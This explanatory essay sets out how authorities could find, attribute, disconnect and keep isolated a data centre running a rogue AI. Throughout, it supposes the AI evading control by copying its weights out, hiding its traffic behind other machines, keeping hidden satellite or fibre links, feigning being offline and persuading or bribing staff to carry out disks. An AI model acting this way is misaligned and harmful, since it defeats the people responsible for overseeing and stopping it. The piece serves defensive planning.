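Someone has to find the building and realise that a rogue AI is running there. The largest AI data centres are easy to see from orbit because they are big, give off a lot of heat and need heavy power lines, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think governments could quite possibly find every relevant site as long as training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips, though they call their ideas first drafts. The cluster in the example has 8,000 chips, and from above it might look like an ordinary data centre or a small factory.

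A site that makes its own electricity needs constant fuel deliveries. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate about one tanker of diesel a day for 10,000 chips. That is less than half as many tankers per chip as the earlier estimate of two a day for 8,000, perhaps because they assume larger tankers or leave out cooling. Under either estimate, someone watching the road would probably notice the deliveries.

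Barnett and colleagues consider chip shipment records and data centre inspections technically ready to use. Chips that report their own location are much less developed. Shipment records would be most useful if governments started keeping them before an emergency, since a cluster may run on chips bought years earlier.

Finding a data centre doesn't show what the AI inside it is doing. OpenAI monitors its models by reading the reasoning they write before they act, which takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. But an outsider watching the cables would see mostly encrypted traffic. In two of the scenarios compared in *what if agent 4 breaks out*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the AI copies itself out without anyone noticing. The first good evidence might therefore come from a worried employee who knows whom to tell and isn't too frightened to do it.

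### Attribute harm to it

Investigators then have to connect the harm to this site. They don't need to know whether a person or an AI is in control, because disconnecting the building would stop either from sending more instructions. That makes their task easier than the one in RAND's exercise, where participants needed to know whom to treat as an enemy. Even so, the participants were willing to isolate suspicious data centres before they knew who was behind the attack.

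A carrier's records could help link the site to attacks. If a rented server in another country repeatedly attacks a hospital just after receiving data from the site, the site is probably directing the server. The AI could make this link harder to detect by routing its traffic through other people's machines, as North Korean hackers do, by adding delays, or by using popular services such as Gmail.

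Investigators could disconnect a suspected cluster for an hour and see whether attacks elsewhere stopped, which might show whether the cluster was directing them. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 similarly suggested that infected computers there depended on a controller abroad. But programs elsewhere might keep running without new instructions, so continued attacks wouldn't rule the cluster out. The test would also warn the AI, as Afghanistan's false start could have done, so anyone who tries it should probably be ready to leave the cluster disconnected.

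### Decide to cut it off

For disconnection to work, somebody who controls the links has to accept the evidence and act before the AI copies itself. Host governments have clear legal powers to disconnect a site, but they may have good reasons not to use them. At $2 per chip per hour, a site with 8,000 chips could earn $384,000 a day, or about $140 million a year. Some of that income may go to officials or to an armed group that protects the building, as scam gangs' money does in Myanmar. The cluster might also do useful work for the country's banks and ministries.

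Foreign governments could offer to replace the income. Replacing a month of it would cost less than $12 million, which is cheap if the AI is dangerous. But other governments might learn that sheltering a suspicious data centre pays, and an AI that steals money could offer more. If the host still refuses, foreign carriers and satellite companies can disconnect the site from their side.

Evidence may also arrive too slowly. OpenAI's monitoring partly avoids this, because a run stops if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. Carriers could adopt a similar rule for AI data centres, blocking a site's traffic first and restoring it if a review finds no danger. This would sometimes disconnect innocent customers, and competitors might file false reports. The rule seems reasonable for one building if the review takes a day or two and somebody compensates the owner for mistakes, but it would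 be much harder to defend for a whole country.

### Cut every link

The people disconnecting a cluster need to know about every connection and have someone ready to close each one at about the same time. For a site with two carriers and one satellite company, that could take three phone calls. A cluster whose agents expected to be cut off might also have a hidden fibre to a nearby village, a dish registered to another business and mobile phones on a neighbour's network. One Starlink terminal could carry everything 12,500 agents write, so the disconnection could largely fail if it missed a single link.

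The order of disconnection also matters. The satellite terminals should be disconnected first, as they were in Uganda, but the carriers and the electricity company should cut off service within minutes. A government that exempted part of the site, perhaps because a bank used it, might leave the AI a way out, as Iran's exceptions could have done.

Nobody could be sure immediately that the cut was complete. The attacks and the activity on the AI's known accounts might stop, but an AI with a hidden link could pretend to be offline. Inspectors inside the building could trace the cables and search the roof. Without access to the building, investigators would have to rely on radio surveys and watching for new activity, and either could miss a link that the AI used for a few minutes a day.

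### Keep the links cut

The cut has to last until someone turns off the machines or removes the AI from them. Myanmar's scam compounds had over 1,000 satellite dishes within 13 days of losing their Thai internet connections. A host that makes money from the site might quietly reconnect it once foreign attention faded.

The people in the building are a risk too. The AI could still talk to technicians and guards through local screens and promise them money or persuade them that the accusations were false. One of them might then carry a disk out or bring in a satellite terminal. Replacing the staff with people the AI has never met would help, but the host would have to allow it.

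The most serious objection to disconnecting a cluster is that copies of the AI may have left before the cut, which would not affect them. A carrier's traffic records could sometimes rule this out. If the site has uploaded less data than its model weights contain, no complete copy has left over that connection. But a cluster sending only 16 Mbps would take about five days to upload as much data as the compressed version of Kimi K3 contains. After that, the total alone can't rule out a copy, and encryption may hide what the traffic contained. The records also don't show copies carried out on disks or sent over hidden links, and they matter little if the AI runs on public weights that anyone can download.

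Cutting off the original site can still help after a copy has escaped. A copy on one rented server could run about 100 agents, a thousandth of what the cluster ran. If it doubled its hardware every month, it would need ten months to regain the cluster's capacity, which would give investigators time to look for the copy. A copy that reached another large data centre could recover in hours, so warning the companies that rent out large numbers of chips would be as urgent as cutting the cables.
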